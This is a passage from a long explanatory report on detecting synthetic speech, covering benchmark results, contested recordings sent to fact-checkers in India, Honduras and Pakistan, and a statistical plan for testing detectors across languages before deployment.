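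The first four rows also help to separate the effect of language from that of the synthesizer. In all four languages, training uses Common Voice and the second test uses M-AILABS audiobooks. German and Spanish share both synthesis methods used in training and most of those used in the tests, and their results are similar. English and Russian share a different pair of training methods, and three of the four detectors do far worse on both. English is more closely related to German than to Russian, so the results vary with the synthesizer rather than the language. But the M-AILABS speech in each language comes from only three to five readers, and an unusual voice or microphone could account for part of a result.

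The second test shares some speech synthesis software with the training data. Most of its methods first generate speech from text and then convert it to the target voice. For Russian and Romanian, the text-to-speech model, VITS, also appears in training, and only the voice conversion program is new. wav2vec 2.0 still had an EER of 35.66% in Russian, so a new conversion program and a new source of recordings were enough to make detection much less accurate.

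Differences in audio compression may have contributed to these results. Common Voice distributes its recordings as MP3 files, and the paper does not mention compressing the synthetic copies in the same way. A detector that treated MP3 traces as a sign of genuine speech could score almost perfectly in the first test and fail when the genuine speech came from elsewhere. Training on synthetic clips compressed in the same way would test this.

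Thresholds failed in XMAD-Bench too. On Romanian clips, half genuine and half synthetic, the Whisper detector had an EER of 2.17% but an accuracy of only 75.72%. Adding mild noise raised the EER to 4.64% and the accuracy to 80.77%. The noise made the ranking worse but happened to move more clips to the correct side of the threshold.

The researchers also trained detectors on the five other languages and tested them on English and Mandarin. With Common Voice speech and the synthesis methods from the first test, the EER of wav2vec 2.0 was 0.01%, so a new language alone caused almost no loss. With the new sources and methods, it rose to 11.82%, less than half of the 28.77% and 25.43% it had after training on English or Mandarin itself. Training on a wider range of synthesis methods probably helped more than training on the test language, though some of the test methods also appeared in the training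 data. For example, the German and Spanish training clips and the English test clips all use OpenVoice, a voice conversion program.

XMAD-Bench can't show how detectors handle circulating fakes, because all its synthetic speech comes from open-source programs and none has been edited by a forger or uploaded to social media. ML-ITW includes speech that has been through both steps, and its EERs are mostly higher. This difference doesn't measure the platforms' effect, because the detectors, training data and synthesizers also differ. Uploading XMAD-Bench's matched clips to the seven platforms and downloading them again would measure that effect directly.

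## Disputed recordings sent to fact-checkers

The clips in ML-ITW and XMAD-Bench were labeled as real or fake. Fact-checkers more often receive a recording that one politician presents as evidence of a scandal and another dismisses as fake, and they may never learn whether it was real. WITNESS, a human rights nonprofit, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes such recordings from journalists and local fact-checkers to forensic experts. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepts them from the public.

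### Two clips attributed to an Indian minister

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party in the state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings that he attributed to Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister. In a noisy 26-second clip, the speaker accuses members of his party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In a much clearer 56-second clip, the speaker disparages his party and praises Annamalai's. Analysts noted a southern Indian accent in the speech, which is in English, so the case concerns accent rather than language. Thiagarajan called both recordings fabricated and pointed out that nobody had claimed to be their source.

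For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), WITNESS arranged three independent analyses:

| Team | 26-second clip | 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its detector |
| University of Naples Federico II | Authentic at first, then less like Thiagarajan, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
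| Reality Defender | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The Naples team compared the clips with 50 minutes of clean speech by Thiagarajan from YouTube. This method measures how much a voice differs from the real speaker's, and noise can increase that difference as easily as a poor clone can. Reality Defender based its verdict partly on missing words, which it took as a sign that a voice converter had failed to pronounce them, but a bad microphone or a weak connection can also cut out words. Thiagarajan cited the clip's distortions as proof of forgery.

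All three teams accepted the clearer, 56-second clip as genuine. DeepMedia did so partly on the grounds that, according to its chief executive, no text-to-speech system of the time could easily produce English with that accent at that quality. That argument is now dated, since it holds only until synthesizers improve, and it doesn't rule out that someone cut and rearranged genuine speech. Nobody has produced an original file or a confession, so the three teams' agreement is the best evidence available about this clip. The 26-second clip remains unresolved.

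### Three Spanish recordings from Honduras

In a larger leak that began on 30 April 2026, a site called Hondurasgate released 37 recordings, reportedly taken from WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, according to The Fourth Turning Point's *Hondurasgate*. Several supposedly feature Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras. WITNESS's partners in Honduras asked whether AI had generated or altered the recordings, and the news site Criterio.hn referred three of them to the Rapid Response Force.

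Two companies, Deep Media (the DeepMedia of the Thiagarajan case) and Cauth AI, analysed the recordings. The force's case report of 26 May, which appears in Criterio.hn's *Hondurasgate* (2026), gives each company's findings, its method and its own account of the limits:

| Subject of the recording | Deep Media | Cauth AI |
|---|---|---|
| A request for money for a media campaign | Probably real, with one suspicious moment at 1:56 | Real |
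| The use of force to keep control | Possibly manipulated, with the strongest signs at 12 seconds | May be manipulated, with a change at 14 to 15 seconds |
| Churches and the memory of past events | Little evidence of AI, at a constant low level | Possibly manipulated, with an irregularity at 2 to 3 seconds |

Deep Media at first found signs of manipulation in all three recordings. It had joined the files into one and converted them to MP3, which compressed the audio again before its detectors ran. When it later gave details for each recording, it classified the request for money as probably real. The report's summary still describes the other two as "likely manipulated", a stronger verdict than either company reached.

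Cauth AI's staff relied on automatic detectors and did not listen to the recordings. Some of the detectors may not have been trained on narrowband phone calls, which the files resembled, so the staff disregarded the overall scores and looked for patterns over time. For example, the pauses in the request for money were about 250 times louder than those in the recording about force, and Cauth AI took the quieter pauses as a sign of voice cloning. But noise suppression on a phone can make a genuine speaker's pauses just as quiet.

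Deep Media suggested that a forger might have made the audio sound like a phone recording to hide traces of AI. That is possible, but a genuine phone recording would sound much the same, so poor sound quality is consistent with both a real and a fake recording.

Other analyses of the leak did not settle whether the recordings were authentic. Graudio Forensics (2026), in *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio*, estimated a 72% probability of synthetic speech in a conversation apparently from the same leak, but added that a firm conclusion would require the original files and the recording device. Drop Site News' *Hondurasgate* reported that an analysis had found key files authentic "with moderate confidence". These results need not contradict one another, because the analysts may have examined different files among the 37.

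Hondurasgate cited an analysis by the voice technology company Phonexia that supposedly found the voices very probably human. Phonexia told WITNESS's partners that it had not contributed to any verification. Yet *Denuncia Contra Juan Orlando Hernandez* (2026), a criminal complaint against Hernández published by Criterio.hn, cites press reports and treats the recordings as corroborated by Phonexia's software. Someone else could have run the software, but in that case the complaint relies on an analysis whose operator and settings are unknown.

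### Languages and formats that tools can't handle

Experts repeatedly named language as a limitation in the force's 2025 cases. Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects were missing from detectors' training data. Some experts also lacked knowledge of the language and context, so they had to rely on the tools alone and could not spot likely false alarms or misses.

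In Cambodia, a leaked clip supposedly captured a former prime minister ordering an assassination. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) reports that some tools could not analyse the clip at all because they did not support Khmer, and that noise and heavy compression interfered with the others. For a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, analysts reported low confidence because their detectors had never been trained on that kind of audio.

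Many recordings also reach the force as copies. An alleged WhatsApp conversation involving the former Bolivian president Evo Morales arrived as a recording of the audio playing on another device. When detectors perform poorly, the experts can sometimes use other methods. A native Spanish linguist helped authenticate a recording of Morales by examining its speech rhythms and grammar. In another Bolivian case, a team cloned the voice of the businessman Marcelo Claure and compared the clone with the disputed recording. This comparison shows how one synthesizer reproduces his voice, but a forger may have used a different one. It also requires genuine samples, which are scarce for people who rarely speak in public.

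### From a WhatsApp tipline to a published verdict

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened in March 2024, shortly before India's general election, as a project of the Misinformation Combat Alliance. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024), by the unit's head, describes its procedure. A person sends an audio or video file to a WhatsApp tipline, and staff review it. If they suspect AI was used, they run several detection tools. When at least three tools indicate AI, the unit asks outside forensic experts for an analysis, then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

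Requiring three tools to agree reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. Suppose the unit ran five tools, each with a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 40%, and their errors were independent. At least three would flag a genuine recording less than 1% of the time, but a synthetic one only 68% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because tools trained on similar English data are likely to fail on the same Telugu or Tamil recording.

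Raina found synthetic speech harder to identify than synthetic video, especially with background noise or music. After discussions with Raina, Singh (2025) reported in *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* that Indian fact-checkers considered fake audio the more urgent problem. The unit added another audio detector, from Aurigin.ai, according to Biometric Update's *Aurigin.ai integration to boost audio analysis for deepfake detection collaboration*. But contradictory results remain a difficulty, according to *What is the DAU* (2026) by Tattle, the technology group that prepared the unit's case data for public release.

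A verdict on a disputed recording may settle little, as a 57-second Telugu clip from April 2024 shows. In it, an angry woman insults people who cannot be heard. Social media users identified her as Nara Bhuvaneswari, the wife of the politician Chandrababu Naidu. His party called the clip a deepfake. *Bhuvaneswari's Audio* (2024) describes the analyses that NewsMeter commissioned. Hany Farid's laboratory at Berkeley found nothing odd in the accent or intonation and argued that AI could not convincingly imitate strong anger. The start-up ContrailsAI cloned the voices of several Telugu politicians, found that the clones lacked the clip's voice quality and intonation, and judged the clip mostly real.

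Neither group confirmed that the speaker was Bhuvaneswari, and nobody traced the source. Even if the clip was not made by AI, the speaker could be another woman. The clip also ends with a sudden echo, which may indicate editing.

### Forty-five votes out of seventy

Using more detectors does not necessarily make the answer more certain. In August 2026, Soch Fact Check investigated a recording of an alleged quarrel between two Pakistani politicians, Salman Akram Raja and Mashal Yousafzai, in their party's WhatsApp group. No news organization it reviewed had published an original file or documented where the recording came from.

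Six detectors on DeepFake-O-Meter, a platform from the University at Buffalo, gave scores between 79.1% and 100% for synthetic speech. The six included versions of LCNN, RawNet2 and AASIST, designs that Li and colleagues found did little better than guessing on social media clips. A score of 100% from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a recording is synthetic, even when several detectors agree.

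Northwestern University's system then ran 70 detectors on the whole recording and on each half. Forty-five classified the whole recording as fake, 63 the first half and 39 the second. If each detector had a 20% chance of a false alarm and their errors were independent, 45 false alarms on one recording would be almost impossible. But if compression or clean silence causes the same error in many detectors, the 45 results may not be independent evidence that the recording is fake.

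Two human analysts found that the two halves of the recording had different background noise, with none detectable in the first, and concluded that someone had joined separate recordings. This is good evidence that recordings were joined, but not that any speech was synthetic. If the politicians argued through voice notes, each one's part would be a separate recording anyway, a possibility Soch Fact Check does not discuss. Soch Fact Check rated the recording "likely fake" but acknowledged that the analysis could not establish how much of it was synthetic.

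### Journalists' tests of commercial detectors

Journalists can rarely confirm which tool was right about a disputed recording, so some have tested the tools on clips of their own. For NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024), reporters submitted 84 English clips of five to eight seconds to three companies. About half were genuine broadcasts by three NPR reporters. The rest were clones of the same voices saying the same words, all made with one synthesizer, PlayHT.

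| Tool | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Pindrop Security | 3 | None |
| AI or Not | About half | None |
| AI Voice Detector, threshold of 60% | 20 | None |
| AI Voice Detector, revised scale | 5 | 32 |

AI or Not mostly missed clones. After NPR named the synthesizer, the company released an updated model that caught most of the clones but flagged more genuine voices. After an interview with NPR, AI Voice Detector began counting any score between 20% and 80% as inconclusive. The scores stayed mostly the same, but its errors fell from 20 to 5 because it no longer gave a verdict on 38% of the clips.

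The NPR results are now dated, and they covered only clean English from professional speakers. In *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* (August 2025), the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested detectors on ten clips, some partly synthetic, in several languages. Hiya's tool was right on four clips, three of them in English, wrong on three and inconclusive on three. Deepfake Total, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, was right on seven, wrong on one and inconclusive on two. On DeepFake-O-Meter, the six audio models' scores for the same clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%.

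Ten clips are too few to rank the tools. If the clips were a random sample, seven correct verdicts out of ten would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 93%. DW does not separate false alarms from misses. It also discloses working relationships with Fraunhofer and with a product that includes Hiya's tool.

### Why casework doesn't yield an error rate

According to WITNESS, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the force's cases, for reasons including heavy compression and unsuitable training data. The figure covers images and video as well as audio, and comes from cases that local fact-checkers could not resolve themselves, so it probably overstates how often tools fail on ordinary recordings.

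Individual cases can prove that a kind of failure occurs. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on the same clip, as on DeepFake-O-Meter, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because both may be making the same mistake. A few correct verdicts are also weak evidence of accuracy. Even a tool that was right on five randomly chosen recordings could plausibly have an error rate as high as 45%.

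Measuring the rate would require many recordings of documented origin. For synthetic recordings, a synthesizer company's records can sometimes provide that documentation. Raina reports that ElevenLabs banned several users after the unit alerted it to misuse, which suggests that the company could trace clips to accounts. Genuine recordings are harder to document, since a person who leaks a private call has good reason to stay anonymous.

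### Disowning a genuine recording, or clearing a fake

WITNESS estimates in its *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) that about a third of the cases it receives involve authentic media that someone has wrongly called AI-generated. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own campaign speech as a deepfake, although it showed a large crowd from several camera angles. A leaked phone call has no such visual evidence to support it. If a detector wrongly flags the call as synthetic, the speaker can cite an apparently independent result to back his denial, and journalists may drop a true story.

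A detector can also make a fake recording seem authentic by failing to flag it. In 2024, the Indian news site The Wire tested four voice notes attributed to opposition figures in Maharashtra. A tool from TrueMedia.org found substantial evidence of AI in three but little in the fourth, probably because it lasted only five seconds, as Candid.Technology reported. The Wire also found that none of the voices matched the speakers' public interviews. If the five-second note had circulated alone, its low score could have helped it pass as genuine.

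The balance between the two harms, discrediting genuine recordings and clearing fakes, depends on the mix of recordings people submit. Suppose 300 disputed recordings include 100 genuine and 200 synthetic ones, and a detector's false alarm and miss rates are both 10%. It would label 10 genuine recordings as synthetic and 20 synthetic recordings as genuine. About 5% of its "synthetic" verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 18% of its "genuine" verdicts.

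## How to test a detector before deployment

To learn a detector's error rates before deployment, a newsroom, bank or hotline has to test it on recordings already known to be real or synthetic. The measured rates depend heavily on which recordings it picks, an effect Kwok and colleagues have quantified.

### Cross-testing

Most tests pair one kind of genuine speech with many synthesizers. Kwok and colleagues varied both, and computed a separate equal error rate (EER) for all 1,476 pairs of their 164 synthesizers and nine kinds of genuine speech. If *F*ₖ is the false alarm rate on genuine speech of kind *k*, and *M*ₘ is the miss rate on synthesizer *m*, then

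$$\text{EER}_{k,m}=\frac{F_k(\hat\tau_{k,m})+M_m(\hat\tau_{k,m})}{2},\qquad \hat\tau_{k,m}=\arg\min_\tau\left|F_k(\tau)-M_m(\tau)\right|$$

Each pair thus has its own EER threshold. For each kind of genuine speech, Kwok and colleagues then reported the average over all synthesizers and the worst case:

$$\text{mEER}_k=\max_m\ \text{EER}_{k,m}$$

They chose the maximum because a forger is likely to use whichever synthesizer is hardest to detect. They argue against merging the nine worst cases into one figure, since someone who screens news needs the result for news.

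The best of their three detectors combined an XLS-R encoder with simple linear classifiers:

| Genuine speech | Average EER | EER, hardest synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences, studio | 1% | 31% |
| Audiobooks, clear | 3% | 43% |
| Emotional speech | 4% | 57% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 7% | 73% |
| Social media (In-the-Wild) | 8% | 65% |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 10% | 69% |
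| Celebrity interviews, first set | 12% | 75% |
| Celebrity interviews, second set | 12% | 72% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

Over all nine rows the detector averages 8%, and the other two average 9% and 11%. The worst cases run from 31% to 90%, even though these averages suggest a usable tool. Picking the highest of 164 results somewhat exaggerates the worst case, because a few synthesizers will seem hard to detect by luck. But with hundreds of clips per synthesizer, luck adds only a few points and can't turn 14% into 90%. The averages may also make the detectors look better than they are, since 123 of the 164 synthesizers come from the ASVspoof data of 2019 and 2021.

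The 1% in the top row comes from VCTK, the corpus that also supplied the genuine speech in the detector's training data. The two meeting rows come from one corpus that has both headset and distant-microphone recordings. Switching from the headset to the distant microphone doubled this detector's average EER but didn't change the averages of the other two detectors.

The other two detectors did worst on interviews, with average error rates of 15% to 22%. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to fast speech in noisy public places, but they did not test that explanation. Both interview collections come from video datasets, so audio extraction and compression could also be responsible.

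### What pooled results and separate thresholds hide

A single error rate computed over all the recordings mostly reflects the largest groups. When Kwok and colleagues combined two subsets with EER thresholds of −3.78 and 1.95, the combined threshold was −3.67, close to that of the first subset alone. It moved towards 1.95 only when they cut the first subset to a tenth or a hundredth of its size.

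An overall error rate can hide the fact that a detector is useless in one language. Suppose a test has 9,800 genuine clips in Hindi and 200 in Swahili, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the Hindi clips and 60% of the Swahili ones. That makes 196 + 120 = 316 false alarms in 10,000 clips, or an overall rate of 3.2%.

Computing an equal error rate (EER) for every pair keeps large groups from outweighing small ones, but it also resets the threshold each time. A deployed detector has a single threshold, so this hides any shift in scores relative to it. Cross-testing is therefore a good way to decide which recordings belong in a test, but errors should be measured at one fixed threshold.

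### A plan for voice notes in three languages

Published results offer little guidance to a service that receives voice notes in Hindi, Swahili and Portuguese and wants to flag synthetic ones for a person to check. With one threshold carried over from older benchmarks, w2v2_300, a detector that Borodin and colleagues tested, caught 97% of the synthetic clips in Hindi and nearly all of those in Brazilian Portuguese, but 28% in Swahili. Another detector, sls, caught at most 5.5% in any of the three languages. The false alarm rates for these results are unknown.

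The service first has to decide which speakers of each language to include. Portuguese speakers could come from Brazil, Portugal or Mozambique, and many Hindi speakers switch to English mid-sentence. The service then recruits 300 speakers of each language from the places it serves. Each one records a single voice note on their own phone, in their own words. They use an ordinary recorder app so that the tester has an original that no messaging app has compressed.

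For the synthetic half, the tester clones the same volunteers saying the same words, which matches speaker, text and language as Borodin and colleagues recommend. The clones should come from several synthesizers that the detector did not train on. If the vendor won't disclose its training data, the tester can use synthesizers released after the detector's last update, though a new synthesizer may contain an old neural codec. Each synthesizer must cover all three languages, or differences between synthesizers could look like differences between languages. A small batch from a synthesizer that the detector did train on serves as a control. If the detector misses those clips too, the novelty of the other synthesizers isn't the main problem.

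Both halves then go through the same messaging app by the same route. Feeding every original into the app through a virtual microphone, as Xue and colleagues did for calls, prevents the detector from identifying clones by the sound of a loudspeaker. It also bypasses the app's normal handling of a live voice, so the service needs another batch of genuine notes recorded directly in the app. If the detector flags these more often than the genuine notes fed in through the virtual microphone, the direct recordings give the more reliable false alarm rate.

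The detector scores every clip twice, before and after sending. Suppose it flags 12 of the 300 genuine Swahili clips before sending and 60 after, with 50 clips changing from "genuine" to "synthetic" and 2 changing the other way. If sending made no difference, the changes should be about evenly split. The speakers, words and phones are identical, so the increase is due to transmission. Comparing clean clips from one group of people with compressed clips from another could not establish this.

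The tester sets the threshold using recordings from people who are not in the main test. With 1,000 genuine voice notes from these people, the tester might choose the threshold that flags ten, a false alarm rate of 1%, and write it down before the main test begins. If the service later changes the threshold because of the results, it needs new recordings to test the new one.

Before running the detector, the tester should check that trivial features can't separate the real clips from the synthetic ones. A small classifier is enough, with the lengths of the opening and closing silences, the length of the clip, and its average and peak loudness as inputs. The tester trains it on clips from some of the volunteers and tests it on clips from the rest. The classifier's equal error rate (EER) should be close to 50%. In ASVspoof 2019, the length of the opening silence alone gave an EER of 15.1%.

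Other datasets have had similar flaws. King lists stretches of digital silence (samples of exactly zero) and telephone artefacts in the 2017 ASVspoof data, which made some of that competition's recordings trivial to classify. He also cites a later competition, ADD, in which genuine and synthetic clips differed in loudness. If the small classifier does well, the tester should find the step that caused the difference and prepare the clips again. Trimming the silences afterwards would also remove room noise, which a detector can legitimately use as evidence.

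### How many recordings are enough

Suppose the detector flags none of the 300 genuine notes in one language. Its true false alarm rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent clips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the largest rate that would still produce such luck 5% of the time follows from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

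If a detector makes no errors on n independent clips, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 clips. Statisticians call this the rule of three (NIST, 2015, citing Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983). When a test does find errors, the rule of 30 applies: after 30 errors, one can be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the measured one. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% needs about 3,000 genuine clips to produce 30 errors.

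Both rules assume independent clips, which is why the plan uses one note per person. If 30 people recorded ten notes each, a detector that dislikes one person's voice would probably flag all ten. With *m* notes per person and a correlation *ρ* between the results for the same person, *n* clips are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 clips count as 55, and a test without a single false alarm would still allow a rate of about 5%. More notes per person are cheap, but more people are worth far more.

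### When synthetic notes are rare

The following table shows invented results for the plan at the fixed threshold, with a miss rate of 5% in each language. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column assumes that 1% of incoming notes are synthetic.

| Language | False alarms in 300 genuine notes | Interval | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3 (1%) | 0.3–2.9% | 49% |
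| Portuguese | 15 (5%) | 3.1–8.1% | 16% |
| Swahili | 60 (20%) | 15.9–24.9% | 5% |

If *π* is the share of notes that are synthetic, the last column comes from

$$\text{share correct}=\frac{\pi(1-M)}{\pi(1-M)+(1-\pi)F}$$

Among 10,000 Portuguese notes, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, would be correct. With the same mix of notes in Swahili, 95 of 2,075 alarms would be correct, or about 5%.

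If half the clips in a test are synthetic, and the detector's false alarm rate and miss rate are both 5%, then 95% of its alarms would be correct. A vendor could quote that figure honestly, but a much smaller share of alarms would be correct in a service where fakes are rare.

The interval for the Hindi false alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from 25% to 74%. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 2,800 genuine notes without a single false alarm.

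The service should publish the Swahili row alongside any average. The false alarm rate averages 8.7% over the three languages, but none of them has that rate. The worst of many results, however, can be too high by chance. If the true rate were 5% in each of 20 conditions, the highest measured rate would probably be 7% or 8%. Testing the worst condition again on new clips shows how much of its result was due to chance.

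A service can also learn something from real traffic without knowing which notes are synthetic. It lets the detector score incoming notes for a few weeks and does nothing with the results. If the detector flags a share *A* of the notes, then even if it catches every fake,

$$F\ \ge\ \frac{A-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If a detector flags 21% of Swahili notes and at most 1% of all the Swahili notes are synthetic, its false alarm rate must be at least 20%. The service has to guess *π*, the share of notes that are synthetic, but the guess can be rough. Even if 10% of the notes were synthetic, the false alarm rate would be at least 12%. This method does not measure how many synthetic notes the detector misses.

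### Choosing which conditions to test

Real voice notes vary in more than language. Suppose the test covers three languages, five synthesizers, three kinds of background and four routes by which a note might arrive: straight from the app, converted to MP3, posted on a social platform and downloaded, or played aloud and recorded on a second phone. That makes 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 180 conditions for synthetic speech and 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 for genuine speech. At 300 clips per condition, the test would need 54,000 synthetic and 10,800 genuine clips. Splitting the results by sex would double the number of conditions.

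Software testers have a standard answer to this problem, which is to choose conditions so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For the synthetic notes, 20 conditions are enough:

| Synthesizer | Straight from the app | Converted to MP3 | Posted and downloaded | Re-recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hindi, quiet | Swahili, music | Portuguese, traffic | Hindi, quiet |
| B | Swahili, traffic | Portuguese, quiet | Hindi, music | Swahili, traffic |
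| C | Portuguese, music | Hindi, traffic | Swahili, quiet | Portuguese, music |
| D | Hindi, quiet | Swahili, music | Portuguese, traffic | Hindi, quiet |
| E | Swahili, traffic | Portuguese, quiet | Hindi, music | Swahili, traffic |

The table pairs every language with every synthesizer, route and background at least once. It needs 6,000 synthetic clips instead of 54,000, and 12 conditions for genuine speech instead of 36. The tester should add any combination that makes up much of the service's traffic, such as quiet notes straight from the app in all three languages.

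A bad result in one cell of the table doesn't identify its cause. If the detector misses half the clips that combine synthesizer B, Hindi and music, the tester has to change one setting at a time to find out which matters. The table can also miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. An automated search for harmful combinations, like the one by Müller and colleagues, is better suited to finding such failures.

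### What published standards require

A 2019 draft of the general international standard for testing biometric systems, which recognize people by their voice, face or fingerprints, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation (ISO/IEC, 2019). A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored samples, a scenario evaluation tests a whole system with recruited people in a simulated application, and an operational evaluation tests the system in its actual setting with its actual users. Kwok and colleagues' cross-testing is a technology evaluation. The voice note plan is close to a scenario evaluation, and the silent run on real traffic is a limited operational evaluation.

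The same standard covers much of the plan's statistics. A contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, includes an annex on test size, with the rule of three and the rule of 30, and a clause on reporting performance across factors. But the final version, by ISO/IEC (2021), excludes error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert a system, as attackers using voice clones do.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks that take place at the capture device, so it applies to a clone played to a bank's microphone but not to one uploaded as a file. Its measures are otherwise close to the plan's, with separate rates for attacks that pass as genuine and for genuine users taken for attacks. *ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, an online guide to the standard, explains that testers must give the first rate for each type of attack. If a system stops every printed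 photo but misses half of all screen replays, they have to report both figures. ISO/IEC also recommends testing in rounds to find the attacks that work, which goes further than testing against a fixed list of five synthesizers.

A proposed ISO/IEC standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, fills part of the gap. It concerns data that an attacker feeds into a system at a point beyond the sensor, and its ballot text calls for a test plan and tests on legitimate users. But it is about biometric systems, which don't include a fact-checkers' tipline that verifies nobody's identity.

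Standards specific to deepfakes are being developed. ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, which covers testing and reporting, is at an early stage, as a working group draft. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, registered *Security evaluation methodology for DeepFake detection model* (2026) in June 2026 and plans to finish it in early 2028. It covers audio, but its summary focuses on security threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models.

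Britain is building its own evaluation framework, which will test detection tools against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (February 2026). The UK government expects the results to set new standards for industry. Until one of these projects produces results, a buyer who wants error rates by language and codec will have to ask for them in the contract.

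### The TRIED benchmark

The WITNESS checklist in *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) comes closer to the needs of fact-checkers. It has about 60 questions for developers, covering a tool from design to retirement. Several match the plan, including whether the training data included telephone-like sound, background noise and social media compression, whether people from different regions and outside the company tested the tool, and whether its accuracy stays the same for different groups of people.

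TRIED sets no error rates, thresholds or sample sizes, so a developer could answer "yes" after testing 20 clips. The scoring is also generous, with three points for "yes" and two for "to do" with a reason. A developer who answered "to do" to everything, with reasons, would score about 120 of the 177 points and qualify as "moderately effective". The testing questions are worth 24 points, so a tool could score nothing on them, get full marks elsewhere and still reach the 143 points needed for "truly effective".

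The checklist is better read as a list of what an error rate leaves out. It covers whether people without technical training understand the result, whether the tool works offline, and whether the developer withdraws it when updates stop. It also includes a comparison between people who use the tool and people who don't, which the voice note plan lacks and should add. anlen and Wojciak describe a case involving a recording of Ghana's president in which human experts noticed that their detector had raised a false alarm. Staff like these may benefit from a detector even if its error rates are mediocre, but a more accurate one may still mislead people who trust it blindly.

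Another question on the TRIED checklist is whether developers check accuracy against previously verified cases. The service can do this itself by keeping a few hundred verified voice notes and scoring them again whenever the vendor changes the model. If the scores have changed, the old threshold can no longer be relied on to give the same error rates. In a submission to NIST, WITNESS (2025) urged it to include TRIED in its standards for evaluating detection. Developers would find it much harder to pass the checklist with promises alone if it were combined with a required sample size and a fixed threshold.

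### Cost, privacy and leaked test data

Most newsrooms can't recruit 900 people, but a smaller test can still rule a detector out. If a detector flags 12 of 60 genuine notes, its false alarm rate is probably between 12% and 32%, which is enough to reject it. If it flags none of the 60, the result is much less conclusive, because the rate could still be as high as 5%. It also makes sense to test the genuine notes first, because a detector that flags a fifth of them can be rejected before anyone pays for clones.

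The synthetic half of the test set can take less work to build than it seems. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, argues for a small number of samples from as many generators as possible, instead of millions from a few. The benchmark has more than 50,000 items, including images, video and audio. This approach is sound for estimating an average miss rate, because synthesizers differ from one another far more than clips from the same synthesizer do. A few clips per synthesizer aren't enough to establish the miss rate on the hardest one, though. Even if a detector catches all ten clips from a synthesizer, its true miss rate on that synthesizer could still be 26%. A tester could screen many synthesizers with ten clips each, then make 300 clips with each of the few that look hardest to detect.

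Privacy is the harder objection, because a voice identifies its owner, a real voice note may mention other people, and many volunteers who would lend a recording will refuse to be cloned. Disguising the voices would ruin the test. As King explains, most voice anonymization uses the same techniques as voice conversion, so a disguised genuine note is a synthetic one. It is safer to use volunteers who consent to cloning and talk about invented matters, but they may speak more carefully than a frightened customer would. The silent run on real traffic compensates for some of this, since nobody has to listen to the notes or keep anything except the scores. The detector should then run on the service's own computers. If the vendor offers only an online service, the recordings have to be sent to the vendor, and the contract has to forbid the vendor to keep them or train on them.

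Once a detector has been trained on the test clips, a good result may reflect only memorization. King warns that any public dataset can end up in the automatically collected data used to train large pretrained models, so a tester may unknowingly use recordings the model was trained on. An encoder trained on the clips without labels learns less from them than a detector trained with the labels, but nobody has shown that the effect is harmless. Microsoft's page for the MNW benchmark restricts it to evaluation. Honest developers will respect that restriction, but it won't stop an automatic scraper from collecting the clips.

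King describes a practice from public competitions that also suits a private test. Organizers provide one set of recordings for development and keep a second set secret until the final evaluation. Even a secret set becomes less useful if the vendor gets the results each time and adjusts the detector until they improve. Replacing part of the set every few months with recordings from new speakers and new synthesizers slows this down. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the recordings for a silence shortcut. The service could let a university examine the clips under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish them once it has stopped using them.

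## Whether detectors keep up with newer synthesizers

Even a careful test covers only the synthesizers that exist when someone runs it. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz argue in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (September 2025) that detectors can't keep up as new synthesizers appear, and that no amount of training data would remove all their errors. Researchers who have retrained detectors on newer synthetic speech report much better results.

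### Errors by release year

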